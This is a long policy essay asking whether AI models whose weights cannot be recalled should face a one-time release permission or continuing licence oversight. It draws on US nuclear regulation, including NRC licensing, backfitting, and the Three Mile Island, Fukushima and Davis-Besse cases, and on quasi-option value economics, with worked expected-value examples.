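# One-time release permission or continuing licence oversight for AI models that cannot be recalled

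## Licences, model weights and recall

Some activities, such as running a nuclear reactor, are so dangerous that the law forbids them until a public authority consents. A company that wants to run a reactor applies for a licence, and the regulator that grants it keeps its powers over the plant for as long as the plant operates. Since at least 2023, US senators and policy researchers have proposed licences for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models too. Unlike a reactor, an AI model is a file that its developer can publish, and once strangers have downloaded it, neither the developer nor a regulator can get the copies back. The question is whether a licence can do anything after that point or only before it.

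### What a licence does

The US legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The statute must give the agency this power, the agency must have discretion in using it, and a court must be able to review the result. A licence is a permit in this sense, because the document's name makes no difference. Permits lie between the legislature exempting an activity, so that nobody needs permission, and banning it, so that nobody can get permission.

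Between these extremes there are two basic designs. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole class of activity in advance, and anyone who qualifies may go ahead unless the agency withdraws the approval. Under a specific permit, the activity stays forbidden until the agency has reviewed the individual applicant's case, usually with extensive evidence that the applicant must supply. Biber and Ruhl think general permits make most sense where the risks or the benefits of each activity are fairly small. A general permit also relies on the agency's ability to step in later, which is in doubt for published models.

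A regulator can continue to oversee an activity after licensing it. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, "licensing" covers renewal, suspension, revocation, amendment and the attaching of conditions as well as the first grant or denial. If a licence has an end date, the holder must make its case again to renew it. The threat of suspension gives companies a reason to comply with the licence's other conditions, since a company that has built a business on the licensed activity has a lot to lose.

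A regulator could control AI models in two ways, both of which begin with an application and a decision. A release permission would be one-time consent to publish a particular model. Continuing oversight would last as long as the licensed activity, and the regulator could carry out inspections, impose new conditions or suspend the licence.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could require a licence at any of these stages, or a single licence that the developer must keep in good standing through all of them. Smith also suggests conditions that apply after deployment, such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can do this monitoring only while the model runs on machines the developer can observe. Licensing is still under discussion in the United States, where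 Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech.

The word "licence" causes confusion because it also refers to the private terms that developers usually attach to models they publish. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes terms that limit commercial use, restrict what users may do with the model or bar them from using it to train a competitor. These terms are contracts, and developers struggle to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites as an example the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited. A regulator's licence, by contrast, binds the developer under public law before the developer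 acts.

### Weights and who holds them

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They start out random, and training on enormous amounts of data adjusts them until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it.

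The same review lists seven levels of access. At the first, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. The second covers chat applications, the third covers interfaces through which a customer's own software sends requests, and the fourth covers services that let customers train the model further while it stays on the developer's side. At the fifth level the developer posts the weights for download. At the sixth it also releases the training data and code, with restrictions on use, and at the seventh it drops those restrictions. Models at the first four levels are closed, which means they stay on servers the developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can cut off access. Models at the last three are open-weight, which means anyone may download the weights. Most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and code to themselves, although people often call these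 models "open source".

A closed model stays closed only as long as its developer can keep the weights secure. A thief who copied them would have their own copy of the model, just like someone who downloads an open one. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. Without the developer's knowledge, the new holder can train the copy for another purpose, remove its safety features, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to other tools and pass on the result.

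Few people have the skill to do all this, and most cannot afford the hardware that the largest models need, but these barriers limit the danger less than they seem to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then need only download. The framework is by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights, so it is unlikely to reflect opposition to openness.

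They also describe the benefits of openness. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, and safety researchers can study its internal workings, which they cannot do through a chat window. Organisations with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, and people who speak languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. A regulator that refuses a release also prevents these uses. The benefits and risks of release are both large because open-weight models are now close to the best available. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as lower-priced competition for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open models lag the closed frontier by only several months.

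Nobody knows how many copies of a published model exist. The best-known place to publish one is the website Hugging Face, which displays a download figure for each model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files, because a single model may consist of many. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that the figure counts repeated downloads by the same user separately. Publishers on one of its business plans can buy a more detailed log of requests, but the log is anonymised.

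Download counts can be too high or too low. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, explains that bots and automated software tests inflate the count, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it at great scale on its own machines adds only one download. Cloud services also keep their own copies, and other sites such as ModelScope distribute models too. Download figures are still good enough to compare models' popularity, which is how *The ATOM Report* uses them. They would be close to useless to a regulator that wanted to collect the copies, because they don't show how many exist or who has them.

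### Three kinds of irreversibility

People who call the release of weights irreversible may mean that an authority cannot revoke its permission, that nobody can stop the hazard, or that nobody can repair harm already done. It may be possible to do one of these things but not the others.

In a study of burying radioactive waste deep underground, Bergen uses the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's distinction between reversibility and retrievability. Reversibility is the ability to change or reverse decisions while a burial site is being developed, and retrievability is the ability to get the waste out again. A government that reverses its decision may still have to retrieve canisters from sealed and backfilled tunnels. Bergen's own standard for a reversible technology is that society must be able to stop developing and using it and also to undo its bad results.

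Revoking a nuclear reactor's licence stops the plant from operating, so the second kind of reversal follows from the first. The third kind does not follow, because spent fuel stays radioactive for a very long time and land contaminated by an earlier accident stays contaminated.

A closed model is much like the reactor. If a regulator withdraws permission to offer it, the developer can switch it off for every customer at once, provided nobody has stolen the weights. Switching it off does not recover money that fraudsters have already taken with its help.

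An authority can revoke its permission to release a model's weights at any time, and the developer must then stop offering the file. But copies already made still work, and their holders can keep using them because they never needed the release permission. Revocation also does not undo any harm already done.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. "Withdrawal" is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. "Recall" is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have it. These definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Act defines general-purpose models separately, but the distinction is also useful for model weights. A developer can withdraw weights in an afternoon by deleting its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies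 that others already have. The Act defines recall by what a measure aims to do, but only the result matters for controlling a hazard, so recall in that sense means getting back or disabling those copies.

Calling the release of model weights "irreversible" can be too blunt. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with irreversibility at the far end, and considers how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Deleting a model from the main hosting sites reverses its release to some degree, because it puts a significant barrier in the way of many casual wrongdoers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A determined wrongdoer can still look for a copy posted elsewhere.

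### The argument for a single gate

From these facts many people draw a conclusion about regulation that sounds almost like common sense. It goes in four steps.

1. A regulator controls a hazard only as far as it can still stop or change it.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop or change the copies.
3. So any control must come before publication.
4. So the regulator must exercise it in one decision, to permit the release or to refuse it.

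The first three steps have wide support. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reasons that every action before release matters more for an open-weight model because its developer, unlike a closed developer, cannot update filters, revoke access or shut the system down once users have the weights. Tse and colleagues stress that opening a model is irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps it closed can still open it later. Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

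The second step is true of the copies, but a regulator might control other things. Tse and colleagues want safeguards that either act before release or keep working after it. For instance, if a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it. Downloaders cannot simply restore that knowledge, although they can still give the model the missing information from outside sources. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for resilience to their risks, which would reduce the harm without controlling the copies.

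The fourth step is weaker still, because oversight before publication can take place in stages. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model this way. Selected security partners first examined it in controlled settings, then more users got access through the company's own service, and finally the company published the weights. A regulator could make a new decision at each stage. Judging each model separately is also a problem because, as Tse and colleagues warn, several releases may each add a small, acceptable amount of risk that together becomes a large one.

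One-time release permission and continuing licence oversight differ on three counts, the first of which is the errors a regulator can make. It can permit a model whose harm exceeds its benefit, or block one whose benefit exceeds its harm. Wrongly blocking a model seems the safer mistake, because the regulator can reverse a refusal later but cannot recall a released model. But the people who would have used the model go without its benefits in the meantime, and a refusal prevents only the marginal risk, meaning the danger the release would add to what other models and tools already make possible.

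A regulator with continuing powers also has more evidence to use. It can wait for the faults, near misses and incidents that appear only in real use, and change its conditions in response. A regulator that decides only once has to rely on tests, expert judgement and experience with earlier models.

The third issue is leverage, meaning what a regulator can still make a developer or others do, and what it can threaten them with. A regulator can always threaten to shut down an operator's running reactor. A developer that has published its weights has already done what it needed permission for, so the regulator's leverage over it depends on what else the developer still wants, such as permission for its next model.

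## How a nuclear licence works after it is granted

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build a nuclear power plant and whether it may load the fuel. Both decisions resemble a release permission for an AI model, but the NRC keeps its authority over the plant for decades afterwards.

### From application to full power

The oldest route to a licence is the two-step process in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company first applies for a construction permit and submits a safety analysis of the design, the site and the accidents that could happen there. NRC staff review subjects including local earthquakes, the surrounding population and the applicant's technical competence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts,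 gives the commissioners its own assessment, and a licensing board holds a public hearing. Once it has its permit, the company builds the plant, writes a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence.

A company on this route can spend years and billions of dollars on a plant before it knows whether the NRC will let it run. In 1989 the NRC added another route, Part 52, under which a single combined licence authorises construction and, on certain conditions, operation. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the acceptance criteria the results must meet (ITAAC). The NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* explains that the agency must find that the plant meets all the criteria before operation may begin. The NRC publishes a notice between 210 and 285 days before the planned fuel loading, giving the public a chance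 to request a hearing. Opponents can argue that the plant fails a criterion, but they cannot reopen the rest of the licence.

Even a combined licence, which is meant to settle everything at once, includes a second check before the reactor can start. The check comes at that point because the nuclear danger begins only when the fuel is loaded and the chain reaction starts. Only two reactors licensed under Part 52 have entered commercial operation, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia. They received their combined licences in February 2012, and the NRC dates their entry into service to July 2023 and April 2024.

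The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC license a commercial reactor for up to 40 years and renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time. Congress chose 40 years for economic and antitrust reasons, not because reactors wear out at that age. Under a combined licence, the 40 years start when the NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria, so construction delays do not shorten the operating period. Almost every US plant now runs on a renewed licence, which allows a total of up to 60 years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Subsequent License Renewal* says the agency is reviewing applications for a further 20. An applicant for renewal must show how it will manage the ageing of parts such as the reactor vessel, the cables and the concrete. Renewal does not reopen every question about the plant, because the NRC can raise safety questions at any time.

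A company that shuts a reactor down for good still holds a licence and answers to the NRC. It must remove the fuel from the reactor and clean up the site, normally within 60 years, before the NRC will terminate the licence.

### How the NRC watches a plant run

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants. These resident inspectors have offices on site and can enter the control room unannounced. They watch tests and repairs and read the operators' logs. The NRC reassigns them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Specialists from the agency's regional offices also visit to check matters such as fire protection and security.

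In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process to turn all this information into decisions. The process gives a colour to each inspection finding and to each indicator that the company reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The colours run from green, the least serious, through white and yellow to red. For many equipment faults, analysts choose the colour by estimating how much the fault added to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red.

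The NRC's response depends on the colours of a plant's results. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections, and a white result brings an extra inspection into the cause. Repeated or severe problems bring in senior NRC managers and can lead to formal orders. A plant in the worst category is not allowed to operate. The steps short of a shutdown are useful because every day of lost output costs the owner a great deal of money, so a regulator whose only option was to shut a plant would usually do nothing.

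Companies must also report problems themselves. An operator must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within eight hours of many lesser events. For the more significant events, it must also send a written report within 60 days. The NRC created the requirements for non-emergency reports in 1983. The reports help other plants too, since a plant that learns of a faulty valve elsewhere can check its own valves of the same type. In *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, NRC staff proposed dropping reports that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action from the agency or duplicate information it can get in other ways.

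If reports and inspections leave a question open, the NRC can ask the company directly at any time before the licence expires. Under section 50.54(f) of the NRC's rules, the company must answer in writing and under oath, and a false answer can lead to prosecution. The NRC uses the answer to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. It must justify the burden of the request beforehand, unless it is only checking that the plant complies with requirements that already apply to it.

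### Orders and the limit on new demands

The NRC's strongest tool is an order. Under *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can start a proceeding to modify, suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order on the licensee. In the order, the NRC must allege violations, hazardous conditions or other facts that justify the action, so it can act even when the licensee has broken no rule. The licensee ordinarily has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing.

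If public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order effective immediately. The licensee can ask the official presiding over the hearing to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on suspicion or error, and NRC staff must then show adequate evidence for the order. The official cannot pause the order in the meantime, so a plant under an immediate suspension stays shut down until the official rules on the request.

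The NRC's *Part Index* also lists sections of Part 50 on criminal penalties, on retaking possession of nuclear material and on operating a plant after the agency has revoked its licence. Retaking the material is recall in the strict sense, and it is possible because reactor fuel is a physical object in a known place.

The backfit rule limits the NRC's use of these powers, which on their own would let it change the terms of a licence every year. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new requirement, or a new interpretation of an old one, after the company has its permit or licence. Under the eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC may normally impose a backfit only if a documented analysis shows that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis can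 include the cost of downtime, workers' radiation exposure and the risk that the change would make the plant more complicated to run.

The NRC does not have to pass this cost test when it makes a plant comply with its existing licence, existing NRC rules or the company's written commitments. The test also does not apply when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires, or when the NRC redefines that level. If adequate protection requires a backfit, the NRC must impose it whatever it costs. This distinction goes back to a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what protection is adequate. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988.

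Plant owners have a good argument for the backfitting rule, because few companies would borrow billions of dollars to build something that a regulator could make unaffordable later. The drawback is that the regulator carries the burden of proof. An old plant may lawfully fall short of what the NRC would demand of a new one if it is adequately safe and the gap is too small or too expensive to be worth closing. The NRC describes backfitting as an expected part of regulation, provided that a formal review comes first.

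### Two accidents that changed other plants

The worst accident at a US commercial reactor began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Misled about how much water the reactor held, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

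In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors saw the danger, but nobody made sure that a clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

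The NRC set out its response in an action plan, and in November 1980 NUREG-0737 listed the requirements it had approved, with deadlines. Plants had to install indicators that showed whether a relief valve was actually open, add instruments that would reveal a poorly cooled core, and have an adviser with engineering training available on each shift. They also had to set up emergency response centres and review the design of their control rooms. Many of these plants had held operating licences for years. The NRC also kept the undamaged reactor next door, Three Mile Island Unit 1, shut until October 1985.

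The cost of the action plan is hard to separate from the cost of other upgrades utilities made in the same years. For comparison, cleaning up the damaged reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC had no authority over that plant, but some US reactors had a similar design, and every US reactor needs electricity to keep its fuel cool. On 12 March 2012 the agency issued three orders. The first required all plants to have equipment and plans for keeping the fuel cool after an extreme natural event, even with all normal power gone. The second required reliable vents at reactors with containment buildings like Fukushima's. The third required better instruments for measuring the water level in spent-fuel pools. Most plants had to comply no later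 than the end of 2016.

On the same day, the NRC used section 50.54(f) to require every plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. Companies bought portable pumps and generators for each site and set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more equipment within a day. The industry estimates that it has spent about $4 billion on post-Fukushima changes, or roughly $40 million per reactor.

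The backfit rule affected how far these changes went. The NRC based the first two orders on adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the costs. For the pool instruments, the commissioners exempted themselves from the rule. After weighing the expected benefit against the cost, they did not require vent filters, which would have trapped radioactive material during an accident. In 2019 they made the main requirements permanent but voted three to two against requiring plants to prepare for the earthquakes and floods that the new assessments had identified. The majority thought the NRC could deal with any serious gap plant by plant.

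### The near failure at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is also the best-known case of continuing oversight going wrong. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel's lid. The cooling water in such reactors contains boric acid, which can corrode the surrounding steel if it leaks. In August the NRC asked similar plants about their nozzles, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001 but never issued it, and instead agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

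In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only the reactor vessel's thin stainless-steel lining held back water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the emergency systems would have had to keep the core from overheating.

The NRC had the power to shut the plant and enough information to draft the order. In December 2002 its Inspector General concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Resident inspectors had worked at the site while the hole grew, and the agency had rated the plant as a good performer. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. The company paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and, in 2006, another $28 million to avoid prosecution. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company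 about $600 million.

Continuing oversight was still useful in this case. The discovery at Oconee led the NRC to ask about the nozzles, and the inspection that followed found the hole. The NRC then kept the plant shut until it was satisfied with the repairs and the management, and in February 2003 it ordered inspections of the vessel lids at all plants of this type. A regulator whose power ended when Davis-Besse got its operating licence in 1977 could have done none of this. But a regulator with every power it needs can still hesitate to use one when doing so would cost a company a lot of money.

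### Decisions meant to be final

The NRC also makes some decisions that it tries not to revisit. A reactor designer can ask the agency to certify a standard design, separately from any site. Licence applicants can then refer to the certified design, and neither the NRC nor the public can reopen the settled questions when the agency considers their applications. The NRC can change a certified design only on limited grounds, for example because the design did not meet the rules in force at certification or because adequate protection requires a change. In August 2025 the agency extended the life of these certifications from 15 years to 40.

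This finality also restricts the builder. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, gives the example of the Vogtle plant, which used a certified design called the AP1000. The certification sorted information about the design into tiers, and a builder needed the NRC's approval to depart from the more protected ones. Nearly 200 licence amendments followed during construction. Some had almost nothing to do with safety. In one case, the protected material included a whole document, so even edits to its bibliography required an amendment.

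The NRC can treat a design as settled because the agency keeps its powers over each plant built from that design. If the first plant turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the agency can shut it down, change the certified design to ensure adequate protection, and order repairs at the others.

The NRC takes a similar approach to early site permits, which approve a location before the company has chosen a reactor. These permits now last up to 20 years. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the expiry date but treating time-sensitive findings, such as those on earthquakes and nearby population, as final for only 20 years unless the holder updates them.

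### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes an 18-month limit for decisions on licences to build and operate reactors. The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until November 2026, to finish them, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. NRC officials said in March 2026 that they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the expected date for the main reactor rule had slipped to late February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled from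 the agency's website.

Part 53, a new and optional route to a licence that suits a wider range of reactor types, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. It gives companies more freedom in how they design and run a plant. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.1502 Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, however, each licence remains subject to the Atomic Energy Act and to the NRC's rules and orders. Part 53 also has its own version of the backfit rule.

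Other changes have made the first decision faster. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for the hearings the agency must hold before licensing. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has demonstrated. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) notes that applicants must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its expert advisory committee to new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

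The July 2026 proposal would change more than all of these. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises 17 parts of it, including 40-year renewals instead of 20-year ones and more freedom for plants to change their safety analysis methods without NRC review. The NRC could also no longer cite making plants more alike as a ground for changing a certified design. The agency expects the package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. In September it proposed further changes, which Newsroom America describes as cutting outdated requirements and giving existing plants more flexibility.

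Much of this reform relies on the NRC's powers over plants that are already running. The agency wants to stop requiring advance permission to build some parts of a plant, because it thinks its requirements for operation will be enough. It would also drop the requirement that plants arrange an independent review of their emergency programmes, because it considers the review redundant given the Reactor Oversight Process. A regulator can relax its checks before operation if it will have other chances to catch a mistake. The danger is that the NRC will loosen its checks both before and during operation, since some of the same proposals would give it fewer occasions to look at a running plant.

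### What these powers depend on

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers the NRC's construction permits and operating licences as one model for approving AI systems. It focuses on approval for three steps: training a model, releasing its weights and giving customers access to it through an interface. But much of the safety of nuclear power comes from what the NRC does after it grants these approvals, and that later work depends on some facts about reactors.

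Each reactor has one identifiable operator, so the NRC knows whom to question and whom to serve with an order. The reactor also stays on one site, where inspectors can have an office and count the fuel. When the NRC required new equipment after Fukushima, it had a complete list of the plants that needed it.

A reactor can be switched off, although its fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The Fukushima reactors that were running when the earthquake struck shut down automatically, but their fuel melted hours or days later because the cooling failed. An order to shut down still stops the chain reaction, and the operator cannot evade it by running a copy of the reactor elsewhere, as someone with downloaded weights could with a model.

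## The costs of wrong release and wrong refusal

A regulator cannot recall published weights, so it should accept less risk when it permits a release than when it licenses something it can later shut down. How much less depends on the model's potential benefits and harms, and on how much of that harm a regulator with continuing powers could prevent.

### When release pays

Suppose a developer asks for permission to publish a model, and the regulator thinks the model is dangerous with probability p. If it is harmless, publication brings a benefit B. If it is dangerous, publication does a net harm H. On average, release is worth

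(1 − p)B − pH

and refusal is worth zero, so release pays when p is below B/(B + H).

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, so any numbers are illustrative. If B is 1 and H is 100, a dangerous model does a hundred times as much harm as a harmless one does good, and the limit is 1/101, or 1.0%. A regulator that is 98% sure a model is harmless should still refuse to let the developer publish it, because the remaining 2% chance of danger is above that limit.

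If a closed model runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator could revoke its permission and stop any further harm. If a share d of the harm has already happened by then, the limit becomes B/(B + dH). With d at 0.05, it rises to 1/6, or 16.7%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would then be acceptable as a hosted service, though far too risky to publish.

The limits depend heavily on H. If H is 10, they are 9.1% without revocation and 66.7% with it. If H is 1,000, they are 0.1% and 2.0%. In each case, the power to revoke makes the acceptable odds of danger 20 times as high, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20.

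The advantage of continuing oversight therefore depends on d, which is small only if the regulator notices the harm early and can act on it. Fraud that builds up over months leaves the regulator time to step in. A single catastrophic attack might do all its damage before anyone traced it to a model, in which case d is close to 1 and the power to revoke is almost useless. The same is true if a thief has already copied the weights.

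### What a trial is worth

A regulator can also postpone its decision and have selected testers use the model while the developer keeps the weights. Suppose p is 2%, and 10% of B is lost because the trial delays public release. The trial catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones, and the developer may publish only if the model passes. For simplicity, this example ignores any benefit or harm during the trial.

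Immediate release has an expected value of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100, or −1.02. With the trial, the model has a 93.1% chance of being harmless and passing, for a benefit of 0.9, and a 0.2% chance of being dangerous and passing, for a harm of 100. The trial's expected value is therefore 0.931 × 0.9 − 0.002 × 100, or about 0.64.

The table compares these results with a permission that the regulator can revoke after 5% of the harm.

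| Decision when p is 2% | Regulator cannot stop the harm | Regulator can stop it after 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | −1.02 | 0.88 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a trial, release if the model passes | 0.64 | 0.83 |

If the regulator cannot stop the harm, the trial is clearly best. If it can, immediate release is slightly better, because the trial delays or blocks many harmless models to prevent fairly little harm. Checks before release and powers after it can partly replace each other, which is also the reasoning behind the NRC's plan to drop some of its advance permissions.

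On these numbers, the trial is the best choice for published weights only when p is between about 0.16% and 7.9%. Below that range, the delay does more harm than the trial prevents. Above it, even a model that passes is too risky to release, so the regulator should refuse without a trial. When p is 2%, refusing without a trial would also be better than holding one that caught fewer than 58% of dangerous models.

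Nearly three in four of the models that fail would be harmless, so most refusals would be wrong refusals. Out of 1,000 models, 18 of the 20 dangerous ones fail, but so do 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A model that fails therefore has a 27% chance of being dangerous. The regulator is still right to refuse it, because that chance is far above the 1.0% limit.

### Why waiting can have value

The idea that waiting has its own value comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

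Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods. Someone who develops the land at once gets a known benefit in the first period, and in the second period the development turns out well or badly. Someone who waits gives up that first benefit but learns which it will be before deciding. Waiting is better if the benefit given up is smaller than the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause.

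The size of the good outcome does not affect the choice between developing the land now and waiting, because a person who waits can still develop it in the second period and collect the gain. Similarly, a regulator that delays a model's release by three months gives up three months of benefit, so it is a mistake to count the model's entire future value as the loss from the delay.

Economists call the extra value of waiting for information quasi-option value. In the example it is 0.64, because holding back the weights is worth 0 without the trial and 0.64 with it. Fisher and Hanemann warn against adding this value to a calculation that already allows for learning. A regulator that has worked out the value of a trial should not deduct more because release is irreversible. Irreversibility reduces the net benefit of acting, but that benefit can still be positive, and Arrow and Fisher never argued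 that irreversible actions are always wrong.

Waiting helps only if it produces information that could change the decision. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody tests a model during a six-month pause, the pause loses six months of benefit and gains nothing. A trial is also pointless when p is very low or very high, because the result would not change the decision.

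When people can learn only by acting, the need for information strengthens the argument for some development. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They think such cases are unusual in environmental decisions, because scientists can normally study land without building on it. With AI models, a hosted service can serve the same purpose as an exploratory well, since it exposes the model to real users and the developer can still switch it off. Releasing the weights to a few strangers is a poor substitute, because any of them can pass on the file.

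The original result holds for all-or-nothing choices but can fail for decisions about amounts, which Epstein (1980) examined in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss his example of a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machinery at the start. Narain and colleagues argue that real exceptions are rare and that even this case fits the theory once flexibility is better defined. Permission to publish one model is close to all-or-nothing, so the original result is a reasonable guide to it. A regulator limiting how capable published models may be is choosing an amount, so it can't assume the result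 holds.

### What a refusal costs

A developer that is not allowed to publish a model can usually still offer it as a hosted service. B is therefore only the benefit that publication adds beyond hosted access, and H is only the additional harm.

That extra benefit can still be large. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that organisations using open-weight models can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices.

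*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry dated 24 July, argues that start-ups and universities can build on open-weight models without paying for training or for the most expensive closed models. It says that the resulting competition among developers and cloud companies lowers prices, and that customers can avoid depending on a single supplier. The letter accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

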